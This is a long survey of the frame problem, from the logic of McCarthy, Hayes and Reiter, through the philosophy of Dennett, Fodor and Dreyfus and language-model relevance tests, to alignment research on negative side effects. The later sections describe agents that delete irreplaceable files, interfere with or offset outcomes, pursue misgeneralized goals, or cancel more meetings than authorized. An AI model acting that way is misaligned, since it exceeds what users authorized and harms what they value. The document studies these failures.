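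Here do(a, s) is Reiter's notation for result(a, s). The condition γ⁺ covers all the circumstances in which an action makes F true, and γ⁻ covers all those in which an action makes F false. So F is true after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was already true and the action did not make it false.

Under the axiom for color, a block is blue after an action if and only if the action was painting it blue, or it was already blue and the action was not painting it another color. Moving a block isn't painting it, so A is still blue after being moved onto B. This approach also gives the right result in the shooting example. Suppose a gun becomes loaded only when someone loads it, and stops being loaded only when someone unloads or fires it. Waiting does none of these things, so the gun is still loaded in S2, and the person dies.

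The "if and only if" in the axioms comes from an assumption that the programmer has listed every cause of change. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, derive the formula and show that this assumption amounts to a set of frame axioms. It implies, for instance, that if F is true and γ⁻ is not, F stays true. Fewer axioms are needed because the variable a ranges over all actions, so one sentence about color covers moving, waiting and everything else that isn't painting.

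In the example with 10 actions and 20 fluents, 20 successor-state axioms replace the 20 effect axioms and the 180 frame axioms. Reiter also used one axiom per action to state its preconditions, which brings the total to 30. This count omits the routine axioms stating that actions with different names are different actions. The successor-state axioms are also of manageable length, because few actions affect any given fluent.

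Reiter called his proposal "a simple solution (sometimes)" in the title of his paper, and its restrictions are considerable. Each action must have one definite outcome, which excludes actions such as flipping a coin. Actions happen one at a time, and nothing changes unless someone performs a named action. The programmer must work out indirect effects in advance and include them in the lists, and must treat the stated preconditions as complete. Reiter thus solved the frame problem partly by setting aside the ramification and qualification problems. Vo and Foo describe the remaining assumptions as two kinds of omniscience, since the solution assumes that the program's actions always succeed and that the program has complete information about what could change each fluent.

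These assumptions fail when the world contains something the programmer did not list. If the axioms mention only painting and wallpapering as ways to change a wall's color, the program will infer that tiling a wall leaves its color unchanged. This weakness is not limited to Reiter's method, because effect axioms can fail in the same way. An axiom that says a person with a brush and paint can paint a wall is false if the paint has dried out.

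A shorter description also doesn't guarantee faster reasoning. *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 1999) distinguishes the representational frame problem, which Reiter's axioms solve, from the inferential one, which they don't. To update its full description of the world after one action in the example, a program must still compute the values of all 20 fluents, even though 18 of them stay the same. Thielscher's alternative represents a state as a single expression and edits only the part that changes.

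Reiter's older rule, from 1980, also proved useful. Under this rule, a fact that holds before an action still holds afterwards if one can consistently assume that it does. In 1987 researchers discovered that Prolog, an existing programming language, could carry out much of this kind of reasoning. By 2001 a program called the RCS Advisor was using a version of the rule to check whether the Space Shuttle could still maneuver after several parts of its control system had failed. Its builders had a good reason to prefer the older rule, which, as Lifschitz explains, handles indirect effects more easily than methods that require a complete list of causes. When an astronaut flips a switch, the direct effect is that the switch changes position, and the other effects follow from how the system works.

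### A problem of description

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved", although philosophers went on to use the name for the wider question of how a reasoner finds what is relevant to a situation without examining everything it knows. The technical solutions suit domains like the Space Shuttle's control system, which engineers could describe almost completely because they had designed it and knew its parts. Within a description like that, a program generalizes very well. Given the 10 actions and 20 fluents, it can predict the result of any sequence of those actions, including sequences that nobody has considered, but it cannot predict the effects of an eleventh action that the description leaves out.

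The frame problem is therefore a difficulty for the programmer, who knows that moving a block doesn't change its color and needs a concise way to tell the machine. In McCarthy and Hayes's design, a program acts only on a proof, so a missing frame axiom tends to leave it idle. A false one is more dangerous, because it can lead the program to prove that a harmful plan is safe. Neither is a failure of learning, because people wrote the program's rules and goal, as they did for MYCIN. Frame axioms predict what will stay the same, but they give the program no reason to keep it the same. Later proposals to penalize side effects try to provide that reason.

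The Yale shooting problem somewhat resembles goal misgeneralization, though the resemblance is not evidence that alignment researchers borrowed from it. Hanks and McDermott's axioms fit two histories, only one of which they intended, much as the training of Langosco and colleagues' agent fit both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level". But circumscription does not select either history, and anyone who examines the minimal models can see the ambiguity. The reinforcement learning agent had to act, and it pursued one goal without any sign that its training also fit the other.

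McCarthy and Hayes came closer to the concerns of alignment in a brief aside about simulating natural selection among computer programs. They thought this method might produce an intelligent machine without anyone understanding intelligence, but they considered it dangerous, because a program whose intelligence its designer did not understand "might get out of control". They did not explain how such a program would end up with the wrong goal. They also expected their own approach, which began from an understanding of intelligence, to succeed sooner.

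## The frame problem as the problem of relevance

In the late 1970s philosophers began using the name "frame problem" for the wider question of how anyone who knows many things finds the few that matter to the task at hand. Both people and machines face this relevance problem. Daniel Dennett, Jerry Fodor and Hubert Dreyfus each gave a different account of why it is hard.

### Dennett's three robots

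In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), Dennett tells a story about a robot called R1, whose spare battery is on a wagon with a time bomb. R1 works out that pulling the wagon from the room will bring out the battery, and does so. The bomb comes out too, and explodes. R1 had stored the fact that the bomb was on the wagon, but failed to infer that its plan would also move the bomb. This is the ramification problem again, and Dennett blames the common shortcut in planning programs of assuming that an action changes only what its definition lists.

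The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before acting on it. R1D1 has proved that moving the wagon won't change the color of the walls, and is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels, when the bomb goes off. Its deductions were all true, but nothing directed it to consider the bomb before it considered the walls.

The third robot, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant and ignores the irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, ignoring thousands of them, when the bomb explodes. R2D1 has to derive and judge an implication before it can ignore it, so ignoring one takes at least as much work as considering it. Dennett cites Marvin Minsky's explanation that this is hard to avoid in classical logic because it is monotonic. Axioms about relevance leave all the unwanted theorems in place and add new theorems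 about their irrelevance. A working robot would have to use the relevant knowledge without examining most of what it knows.

Better predictions would not solve the problem of relevance. Dennett imagines that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect of its plan: 0.7864 that the wheels will make a noise, 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. It would still have to pick out the prediction about the bomb in time. A system could therefore learn every correct generalization from its experience and still fail because it doesn't retrieve the right one when it needs it.

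McCarthy read an early version of Dennett's essay and liked most of it. In his notes, *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), he asked philosophers to use "frame problem" only for the narrow problem, which he considered essentially solved. He suggested "prediction problem" for the wider one, but philosophers continued to call it the frame problem.

### Fodor's argument

Fodor, a philosopher of mind who believed that much of thinking is computation, used the relevance problem to argue that computation could not explain all of it. He developed the argument over several books, and it runs roughly as follows:

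1. Deciding what to believe can draw on anything one knows. Scientists can't rule out in advance that a fact about plants will bear on a theory about stars.
2. How much a fact matters depends on its context, including one's other beliefs. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, the newly bare patch of shelf matters if its job is to clean the cupboard, but not if its job is to make tea.
3. Computation, as classical AI understood it, works on local features. A program handles a stored sentence according to its form, meaning which symbols it contains and in what order. The form doesn't include how the sentence bears on everything else the program has stored.
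4. A program must therefore either check each fact against all the others, which takes too long, or search only some of them, in which case something must already have determined which ones are relevant.

Fodor concluded that computation might explain specialized processes such as vision, which use limited information, but not the general process of forming beliefs. He called the frame problem "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking."

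The first premise is true only if "can draw on" doesn't mean "does draw on". Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, imagine someone choosing a dinner for Granny. He remembers that she likes Italian food and that she praises a restaurant known for its osso buco, so he buys veal. He doesn't remember that she once complained about the quality of veal these days. People never use all the relevant evidence, so Fodor was asking how the mind does so when it doesn't. The psychologist Steven Pinker made the related objection in *So How Does the Mind Work* (2005) that Fodor had credited ordinary common sense with what the scientific community achieved over millennia.

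Fodor's answer to such objections was that someone who considers only ten facts still has to find a good ten, and human fallibility doesn't explain how people manage that as often as they do. Sperber and Wilson proposed that the mind starts with whatever is easiest to notice or remember, continues while this yields new conclusions, and then turns to something else. This works tolerably well because evolution and learning have made important things, such as sudden noises and one's own children, easy to notice. The proposal is plausible, but it relies mostly on evolution and learning to make the right things noticeable, and a program of the 1980s had neither.

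The fourth premise is weaker than it looks, because checking everything can be fast. A search engine can search billions of pages in a fraction of a second and find every one that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin". Murray Shanahan, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the frame problem, uses this example but thinks it doesn't address Fodor's point, since the user has already decided that bananas and mandolins are worth looking up.

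### The fridgeon

Fodor also attacked the assumption behind the logical solutions, that most actions leave most facts unchanged. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on. When he switches it on, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon, so one action changes a fact about every particle.

Suppose a program describes a kitchen with 20 ordinary fluents, and a programmer adds 1,000 more, each stating whether some particle is a fridgeon. Switching on the refrigerator now changes at least 1,000 of the 1,020 fluents. One axiom in Reiter's style is enough to describe these 1,000 changes: a particle is a fridgeon after an action if and only if the action switched the refrigerator on, or the particle was already a fridgeon and the action did not switch the refrigerator off. But "most things stay the same" is true only in a suitable vocabulary,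 and the programmer has to choose that vocabulary without help from the logic.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had made a similar point about learning from experience. He called something "grue" if it is green before a certain date and blue afterwards. Until that date, every green emerald anyone examines is also grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are grue" and "all emeralds are green" equally.

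Sperber and Wilson reply that nothing further follows from learning that a particle is a fridgeon. By contrast, if food is refrigerated, it will keep longer and taste different, and those facts have further consequences. A mind that focuses its effort where it can draw more conclusions will therefore have no use for fridgeons. They admit that this doesn't exclude every bad concept, because many astrological concepts also have a lot of implications.

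Patrick Hayes, who had named the frame problem with McCarthy, replied that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas." Hayes was right that Fodor had changed the subject, since Reiter's axioms solve much of Hayes's problem but don't address Fodor's. But Fodor's problem is also real, and Shanahan, who had worked on the logical problem, treats it more patiently. He separates the question of how sentence-like representations could capture relevance at all from the question of how a process could confine itself to what is relevant in a reasonable time. He thinks engineers who only want useful programs can ignore both questions, but that they remain "a genuine threat" for philosophers who think the mind works by inference over such representations.

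### Dreyfus and the regress of contexts

Dennett noticed that Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) never mentions the frame problem, although many of Dreyfus's complaints come close to describing it. Dreyfus later took up the term. Fodor doubted that a program could search its knowledge well enough to find what is relevant, but Dreyfus thought that people don't find it by searching stored facts at all.

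Minsky had expected that a few million facts about everyday objects would give a machine common sense. Dreyfus answered that storing the facts was the easy part, and that the machine would also need a way to pick out the ones that mattered in a given situation. To use a list of the facts that matter at birthday parties, for example, it must first recognize a birthday party, perhaps by the candles and wrapped boxes. But candles and wrapped boxes are also common in shop windows, so the machine needs another rule for when to count them as signs of a party. That rule also applies only in some contexts, which the machine must recognize too. Dreyfus called this "a regress of contexts". Adding more facts or rules doesn't end the regress, because each one needs a further rule for when to apply it.

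Dreyfus argued that people avoid the regress because they are already involved in a situation and have the skills to deal with it, an idea he took from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. A carpenter at work reaches for the hammer without first perceiving an object of a certain weight and shape and inferring that it is for driving nails. What matters about the hammer stands out because of what she is doing. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, describes the frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" achieve this sensitivity to context. Dreyfus's account is incomplete by that standard. He held that familiarity with the world lets people work out what is relevant even in unusual cases but, as Shanahan points out, did not explain how.

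AI researchers had several replies, including a good one in McCarthy's notes on Dennett. McCarthy was discussing a different regress, from a dialogue in which a tortoise demands that Achilles justify a rule of logic, then justify the justification, and so on. McCarthy thought Achilles should have added that he uses the rule because he is built that way. Similarly, a program doesn't need a rule for applying its last rule, because the machine runs it. This stops the regress, and Dreyfus could have agreed, since people also exercise skills without consulting rules. The remaining dispute was whether programmers could write such a mechanism by hand.

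Minsky and Roger Schank tried to help programs pick out what was relevant by giving them "frames" and "scripts", which are stored stereotypes of common situations. A stereotype directs a program's attention to certain features and lets it assume others. According to Dennett, such programs did well as long as events followed the stereotype or a variation the designers had anticipated. Otherwise, he said, they carried on regardless, like an insect repeating a fixed routine, until a designer added a patch. Rodney Brooks of MIT built robots that responded directly to their surroundings. Dreyfus preferred this approach but said that the robots "finesse rather than solve the frame problem", because they reacted only to a fixed set of features.

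### Irrelevant text in language models

A language model uses a mechanism called attention to compute how much each word in a text should affect its handling of the words that follow. It learns how to assign these weights in training, rather than being given rules about relevance. In the standard design, every earlier word gets a weight. The model therefore processes all the text available to it, quickly and in parallel, whereas Fodor's fourth premise is that consulting everything is impractical.

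One way to test the result is to add useless text. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of random gibberish before questions from four standard tests. They asked eight models each question 20 times with gibberish and 20 times without, mostly with step-by-step reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on every test. But the averages hid changes on individual questions. On one broad exam, GPT-5.4 lost 2.1 points overall but, after a correction for chance, 26.2 points on the tenth of the questions where its accuracy fell most. Other questions became easier. The affected questions differed from model to model, and as few as ten tokens of gibberish had some effect. Reasoning reduced the instability but did not remove it.

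Misleading text harms performance more than gibberish does. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested models from 2025 on eleven sets of tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 when they added random documents, and to 48.0 when they added text written to resemble the question. *QMFOL* (2026) reports that accuracy on logic puzzles fell as the number of superfluous rules rose, up to a maximum of 20. The strongest models lost less accuracy. A check on the most fragile model attributed its loss mainly to the rules themselves and found that the extra length had little effect.

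Training helps considerably. Lee and colleagues rewarded a small model for correct answers, which raised its score with random documents from 35.7 to 38.1. When they also rewarded it for identifying the helpful information, the score rose to 55.5. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that irrelevant documents cut the model's scores by 30–40%, and that training on examples with irrelevant documents reduced the drop to 10%. These results suggest that models learn gradually to pick out what is relevant.

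### Facts that the question leaves out

R1's failure was different, because nothing distracted it. A test closer to R1's case appeared on social media in February 2026, when someone asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. All four recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that people discussing the post online soon brought up the frame problem.

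A model might answer "drive" without taking the car into account, because it tends to choose driving in general. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 100 pairs of questions that differ by a small edit. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the reason for the more laborious option, because a person can carry a lamp. Ten models were asked each version seven times. The table shows how often some of the models, and the people who checked the questions, chose the more laborious option.

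| | When it was necessary | When it was unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

Only DeepSeek V4 Pro distinguished the two versions as well as the raters did, and the raters' scores are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which the raters largely agreed. The stronger models erred mostly in the right-hand column, where they acted on a requirement that did not apply, a mistake none of Dennett's robots made. The models missed a real requirement mainly when some object had to be present, as the car must be at the car wash. When asked about crossing the street to have new tires put on a car, they chose to drive only 46% of the time on average.

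Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 meters to 100 kilometers for seven models whose internal probabilities they could read. The models' preference for walking declined with distance along nearly the same curve as for a trip to a coffee shop. The need to bring the car shifted the curve toward driving by a roughly constant amount, so the models treated that need as one consideration among several, when it should have settled the question. Sperber and Wilson's advice to start with whatever is easiest to notice fails here because the short distance is easiest to notice.

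Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, found that models often have the knowledge they fail to use. Their 1,145 questions ask for plans that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and include numbers that invite calculation. The best of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. That figure is a poor guide to everyday use, because Wu and colleagues selected questions that made a model fail. In a more informative test, they took cases in which a model had noticed the problem and complied anyway, and asked about the underlying fact without the task. The models could often supply it. This is Dennett's distinction between having information and using it.

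These studies used models available by mid-2026, and later models may do better. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) had already reported high scores for several commercial models on a test named after the frame problem. But the test was a single prompt listing ten facts about a city. The models only had to choose which of those facts affected a walk to the library, which is much easier than finding a relevant fact that nobody has mentioned.

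### Whether language models answer Fodor and Dreyfus

Fodor's argument implies that a computer program couldn't find what is relevant across an open-ended range of subjects. Language models do this well enough for people to rely on them for advice about almost anything, which is strong evidence against that conclusion. The third premise is the most likely to be false. A classical program handles a sentence according to its form alone, while a language model's response to a word depends on the surrounding text and on everything the network learned in training. If the argument applies only to classical programs, as Fodor could fairly reply, then it sets no limit on AI in general. The errors that language models still make don't support his conclusion either, since people also overlook things they know.

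Dreyfus's regress argument has held up better than his claim about skilled involvement. Handwritten rules of relevance never worked outside narrow subjects, and language models succeeded without them. Training gave the models dispositions that need no further rule, and McCarthy thought a regress should stop at such dispositions. But the models acquired most of their sense of relevance from text, without a body or anything at stake, which weakens Dreyfus's claim about skilled involvement. Their trouble with absent cars may support that claim, since it concerns where physical things are, but it could equally be a habit learned from text, where a short distance is usually a good reason to walk.

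### Links to alignment

Li and colleagues cite McCarthy and Hayes in their research on language models, so this borrowing is documented. But they study the quality of practical advice, and a model that tells someone to walk to the car wash is incompetent at the task, not pursuing a different goal.

Goal misgeneralization only resembles the frame problem. The idea that Shah and colleagues took from Dennett is unrelated to his robots, and Langosco and colleagues cite no work by Dreyfus. The mechanisms also differ, since R1 had the goal its designers gave it but overlooked a consequence, while the sphere-visiting agent pursued the wrong goal. A better sense of relevance would not correct that goal, because relevance depends on a purpose, as the example of the cup and the cupboard shows.

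## Side effects and unstated preferences

A robot that correctly predicts everything its plan will change still needs a reason to avoid the changes people would object to. Alignment researchers use "negative side effect" to mean harm that a task did not require, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. Their work on this problem contains the clearest documented borrowing from symbolic AI. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) write that the problem "is related to the frame problem in classical AI" and cite McCarthy and Hayes. They also thank Murray Shanahan, who had worked on the logical frame problem, for feedback on their drafts.

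### What stays the same and what ought to

McCarthy and Hayes needed a concise way to state everything that moving a block leaves unchanged. The designer of a reward for a block-moving robot has a similar problem, but must state everything that the robot should leave unchanged. Both lists are very long, and people tend to omit most items because they seem too obvious to mention.

Frame axioms describe the world, while the designer's list contains preferences. The axiom "Moving a block doesn't change the color of the walls" is true or false regardless of what anyone wants, but "Don't scratch the walls while moving the block" expresses a wish that a robot couldn't discover by studying blocks and walls. With a complete set of Reiter's axioms, a robot could prove that its shortest path breaks the vase, and it would still take that path if its only goal was to arrive quickly. The problem of avoiding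 side effects does depend on the frame problem, since a robot can't deliberately avoid a side effect that it fails to predict.

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, had already used the methods of symbolic planning to limit side effects. They took their title from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being, and they thank Steve Hanks, who helped formulate the Yale shooting problem, for discussions. In one of their examples, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files without backing them up.

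Their planner starts with complete information, only its own actions change the world, and the description of each action lists everything the action changes. These assumptions set aside the frame problem and the ramification problem, and let the planner check every listed change against a constraint. The constraint dont-disturb(C) forbids any action that makes C false of something it was true of at the start. Let C be "each file is either on tape or still on the disk". Deleting the file paper.tex would violate dont-disturb(C) unless the file is already on tape. The planner can copy the file to tape first or look for another way to free disk space. If there is no safe way, it refuses the order. A weaker constraint, restore(C), requires the agent to clean up when it finishes, for example by compressing files again, but a direct order overrides this constraint.

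This works only for harms that somebody has thought to list, so the planner would protect the files but still break the vase. The constraints also don't allow for degrees of harm. Weld and Etzioni observe that making an omelet requires breaking some eggs, and that the question is how many.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described the problem of side effects in reinforcement learning. If a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase of water in its path. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but can't foresee every similar disruption, such as short-circuiting a socket or damaging a wall. A reward that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives the rest no value, so the agent may cause a major disruption for a tiny advantage. In a footnote, Amodei, Olah and colleagues wrote that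 this seemed "intuitively" related to the frame problem. Krakovna and colleagues made the connection in their main text two years later.

Amodei and colleagues suggested tackling side effects in general because they are often more alike than tasks are. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but neither should knock over the furniture. These researchers borrowed the form of the problem from symbolic AI, but not its logical solutions. The connection to Weld and Etzioni is weaker. Krakovna and colleagues discuss many earlier methods but not Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb, so this is a case of shared reasoning rather than borrowing.

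### A penalty on change

Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from the task reward at every step, so that the agent receives

r − β·d

Here r is the task reward, d measures how far the agent's new situation deviates from some baseline, and β sets the weight given to that deviation.

Suppose a robot earns 50 for reaching a door and loses 1 for each step. The direct path takes 4 steps and breaks a vase, for a total of 46. The path around the vase takes 6 steps, for a total of 44. Without a penalty, the robot breaks the vase. Now let d be 0.5 when the vase breaks, let the penalty apply once, and set β to 10. The penalty lowers the direct path's total to 46 − 5 = 41, so the robot goes around.

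A flat ban on irreversible changes would also protect the vase, but it would prevent a robot from making an omelet. With the penalty, a robot that earns 50 for an omelet and breaks eggs at the same d of 0.5 still gets 45, which is better than the 0 for doing nothing. Any β between 4 and 100 gives the right behavior in both cases, even though the designer never mentions vases or eggs. But someone has to choose β, and Krakovna and colleagues did so by trying eight values in each test and keeping the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences, which the agent could not observe. A designer who already had those preferences in a form a computer could score would need the penalty less.

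Their measure of deviation, relative reachability, is the average loss of access to possible states of the world:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, N is the number of possible states, and the sum runs over every possible state x. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. The vase is intact in half of the possible states. Once it breaks, the agent can't reach any of them, so d is 0.5. Walking across the room leaves d at 0 because the agent can walk back.

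A simpler measure would only record whether the agent can still return to the baseline, but it would penalize breaking a hundred vases no more than breaking one. Relative reachability penalizes breaking a hundred more, though not by much, because each break halves the number of states that remain within reach. The first vase adds 0.5 to d, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125, and the tenth adds only about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, perhaps learned from human feedback, but the penalty was supposed to make information about people's preferences unnecessary.

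The choice of baseline causes more trouble. One obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, a behavior they call interference.

Another candidate baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. With this baseline, the agent leaves the sushi alone, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. In a second test, the belt carried a vase that would break at the end, and the agent earned a reward for taking it off. The agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, a behavior called offsetting. It did this because the vase was broken in the baseline, so an intact vase counted as a deviation.

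Their solution compares the current state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing on its last step only. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on the belt, they also simulate what would follow from each state. With this baseline, relative reachability avoided both failures, but it can still miss side effects. In their example, an agent is driving a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash, so the penalty ignores any coffee the agent spills.

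These tests took place in small grid worlds, where the agent had a perfect simulator of what would happen if it did nothing. In effect, the frame problem was already solved. The problem with baselines also resembles the one with circumscription. An agent under the penalty tries to cause as little deviation as possible, just as a program using circumscription assumes as little abnormality as possible. Neither principle seems to need special knowledge of the subject, but researchers had to choose more carefully what to minimize. Before they did, circumscription allowed the conclusion that a gun had unloaded itself, and the penalty allowed a robot to take a customer's sushi. The measure of change also depends on how the designer represents the world. Amodei and colleagues point out that a spinning fan may count as constant or as constantly changing, much as turning on Fodor's refrigerator could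 count as changing everything or almost nothing.

Later papers, including *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) and *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), continued to cite McCarthy and Hayes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that researchers still had no consensus on what formal problem the penalties solve. It proposes that a side effect is negative if it reduces the agent's future ability to optimize the true reward, which the agent doesn't yet know.

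### Preferences that people leave in their surroundings

A penalty on all change also discourages changes that people want. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) therefore tried to work out which changes matter to people. They drew the parallel with the frame problem more explicitly than anyone before them. A reward is likely to specify the task but omit what the robot shouldn't do. They called these omissions "frame properties" and wanted the robot to infer them.

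Shah and colleagues infer unstated preferences from the state of the room when the robot arrives, which already reflects what people want because they have been acting in it. Suppose Alice has walked through a room with a vase in it, and half of the convenient routes would have broken the vase. The vase has a 50% chance of being intact if she doesn't care about vases, and a nearly 100% chance if she does. An intact vase is therefore about twice as likely if she cares, and five intact vases on separate routes are about 32 times as likely. Their algorithm applies this reasoning to everything Alice might have done before the robot arrived. It searches for the preferences that make the present state most probable and adds them to the stated reward.

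They compared the algorithm with relative reachability, using the version whose baseline is that the agent never acts.

| Situation | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|
| A vase stands between the robot and the door | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| A fragile toy train runs along a track | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Alice has been picking apples, but the robot has no stated task | Picks none | Picks apples |
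| The train needs a new battery, but the stated reward doesn't mention it | Lets the train stop | Replaces the battery |
| A vase stands far from any route Alice would take | Avoids it | Breaks it |

The last row shows the method's main weakness. If Alice had no reason to go near the vase, it would be intact whether she cared about it or not, so its condition is no evidence of what she wanted. The robot had a different destination and walked through the vase. This failure occurs when the robot knows where Alice started. If she might have started anywhere, some of her possible routes would have crossed the vase, so its survival is evidence of what she wanted.

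The algorithm also inferred from the missing battery that Alice dislikes batteries, since someone who wanted to get rid of them would have left the room in almost the same state. The method requires knowledge of how the world works and features that the researchers chose by hand. Without that knowledge, a robot could hardly distinguish what people had arranged from what would have happened without them. The method reduces the work of listing preferences, but a robot cannot use it to learn a preference that has never affected anyone's behavior.

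### Values too numerous to write down

A more pessimistic argument holds that neither a general penalty nor a list of exceptions can make a powerful system safe. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. In his example, your mother is trapped in a burning building. You can't describe a rescue to the device, so you tell it to increase her distance from the building's center. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air, which fulfills the request.

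You could add a condition that the building must not explode, but she could then fall from a window and break her neck. Each added condition excludes one bad outcome and leaves others. You want her alive, unburned and not traumatized, and you would accept the family dog's death to save her, but not another person's. People don't think of these conditions when they make the wish, because they never consider the plans that would violate them. The device doesn't exclude those plans, so it can produce any outcome the wish allows. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes "an entire human morality". He thinks this morality is finite, because a human brain is finite, but far too large to write down as a list.

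Krakovna and colleagues' penalty, if it worked, would count against this conclusion, because a short general rule would replace most of the list. The penalty might well stop the device from blowing up the building, but it doesn't identify which changes matter most, and in a rescue some large changes are welcome. An agent needs to know more about what people value when its job requires it to change more.

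Lenat and his colleagues faced a similar burden with Cyc, where the knowledge acquisition bottleneck meant that people had to enter common sense one fact at a time. Yudkowsky himself compares the endless patches to a parable from *Artificial Addition*, an essay he had published a few days earlier, in which nobody understands arithmetic and calculators work from a table of sums that experts type in by hand. One character calls the difficulty "a framing problem" and hopes to store enough sums to cover common sense. Another objects that experts could never enter them all.

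Yudkowsky mocks the methods of symbolic AI in the parable and refers to "Arithmetic Expert Systems" in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, so his comparison is a documented borrowing. The argument that there is too much to enter by hand is better classed as shared reasoning, because neither essay cites Lenat or uses the term "bottleneck". His conclusion about values goes further than the bottleneck argument. Cyc usually failed to answer a question when it lacked a fact, but the Outcome Pump may sacrifice a value it lacks to get more of what the wish does mention.

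A third character in the parable wants a machine that learns arithmetic by reading the web. Yudkowsky includes this among the clever ideas that "never work" because they avoid the need to understand arithmetic. His dismissal was wrong as a forecast about common sense, because language models learned common sense largely from web text before anyone had worked out what it is.

### Knowing a value and acting on it

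Matthew Barnett thought this success should change the argument about values as well. His post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) discusses GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that year. GPT-4 could usually give a sensible answer when asked whether an outcome was good, and it generally followed the intention behind an instruction. Barnett argued that a successor's answers could serve as the missing list by providing a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does. He said that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, had expected that function to be hard to specify, and that they should therefore have become more optimistic.

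Replying to Barnett's post, Yudkowsky said he had never doubted that a very intelligent machine could predict what people approve of. In his view, the complexity of wishes mattered because somebody has to get all of it into the machine's preferences, and a model can predict human judgments without being guided by them. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. They might be useful but would not address the main obstacle. In 2024 he added a preface to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* saying that others had misrepresented it and that its example is not about an AI.

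Barnett had anticipated much of this. He wrote that MIRI's researchers never expected machines to lack an understanding of human values, and that getting an AI to care about those values was a separate problem. He claimed that they had considered both problems hard, and that one of them now looked much easier. Some evidence supports him. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI discussed the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom floods a room while filling a cauldron. Soares called this fairly realistic for fictional AI, and said the first difficulty was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. *Value is complex and fragile*, a popular version of the argument from 2012, goes further, stating that an alien mind "wouldn't know what not to do".

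Barnett therefore has a reasonable case about the history, even if Yudkowsky himself always distinguished knowledge from preference. It is harder to say what the new function is good for. One commenter objected that "phone a random person and ask what's good" is also a short instruction, and it doesn't solve alignment. Another answered that a stranger on the phone would be slow and lack context, while a language model could assess every decision as part of the system that makes it. That is a real advantage, but a powerful optimizer would search for outcomes that the function rates highly, including ones as strange as the exploding building. A function that matches human judgment on ordinary cases would have to generalize to cases that no one has considered, and GPT-4's good answers to ordinary questions are weak evidence that it would.

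Whether current models only know human values or also act on them is partly an empirical question. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett grants that GPT-4 might understand morality without caring about it, but finds it more plausible that the model's good behavior generalizes in the natural way. Since then, developers have given language models access to email, files and other tools, so researchers can observe what the models change while carrying out a task.

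### Side effects of AI agents

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorized. A program then checked whether the agent had reached the goal and whether it had made any changes not on the list. For example, one agent was supposed to cancel a single meeting but canceled the whole series. In other tasks, an agent answering a customer's email might be tempted to also comment on an internal ticket about the same problem.

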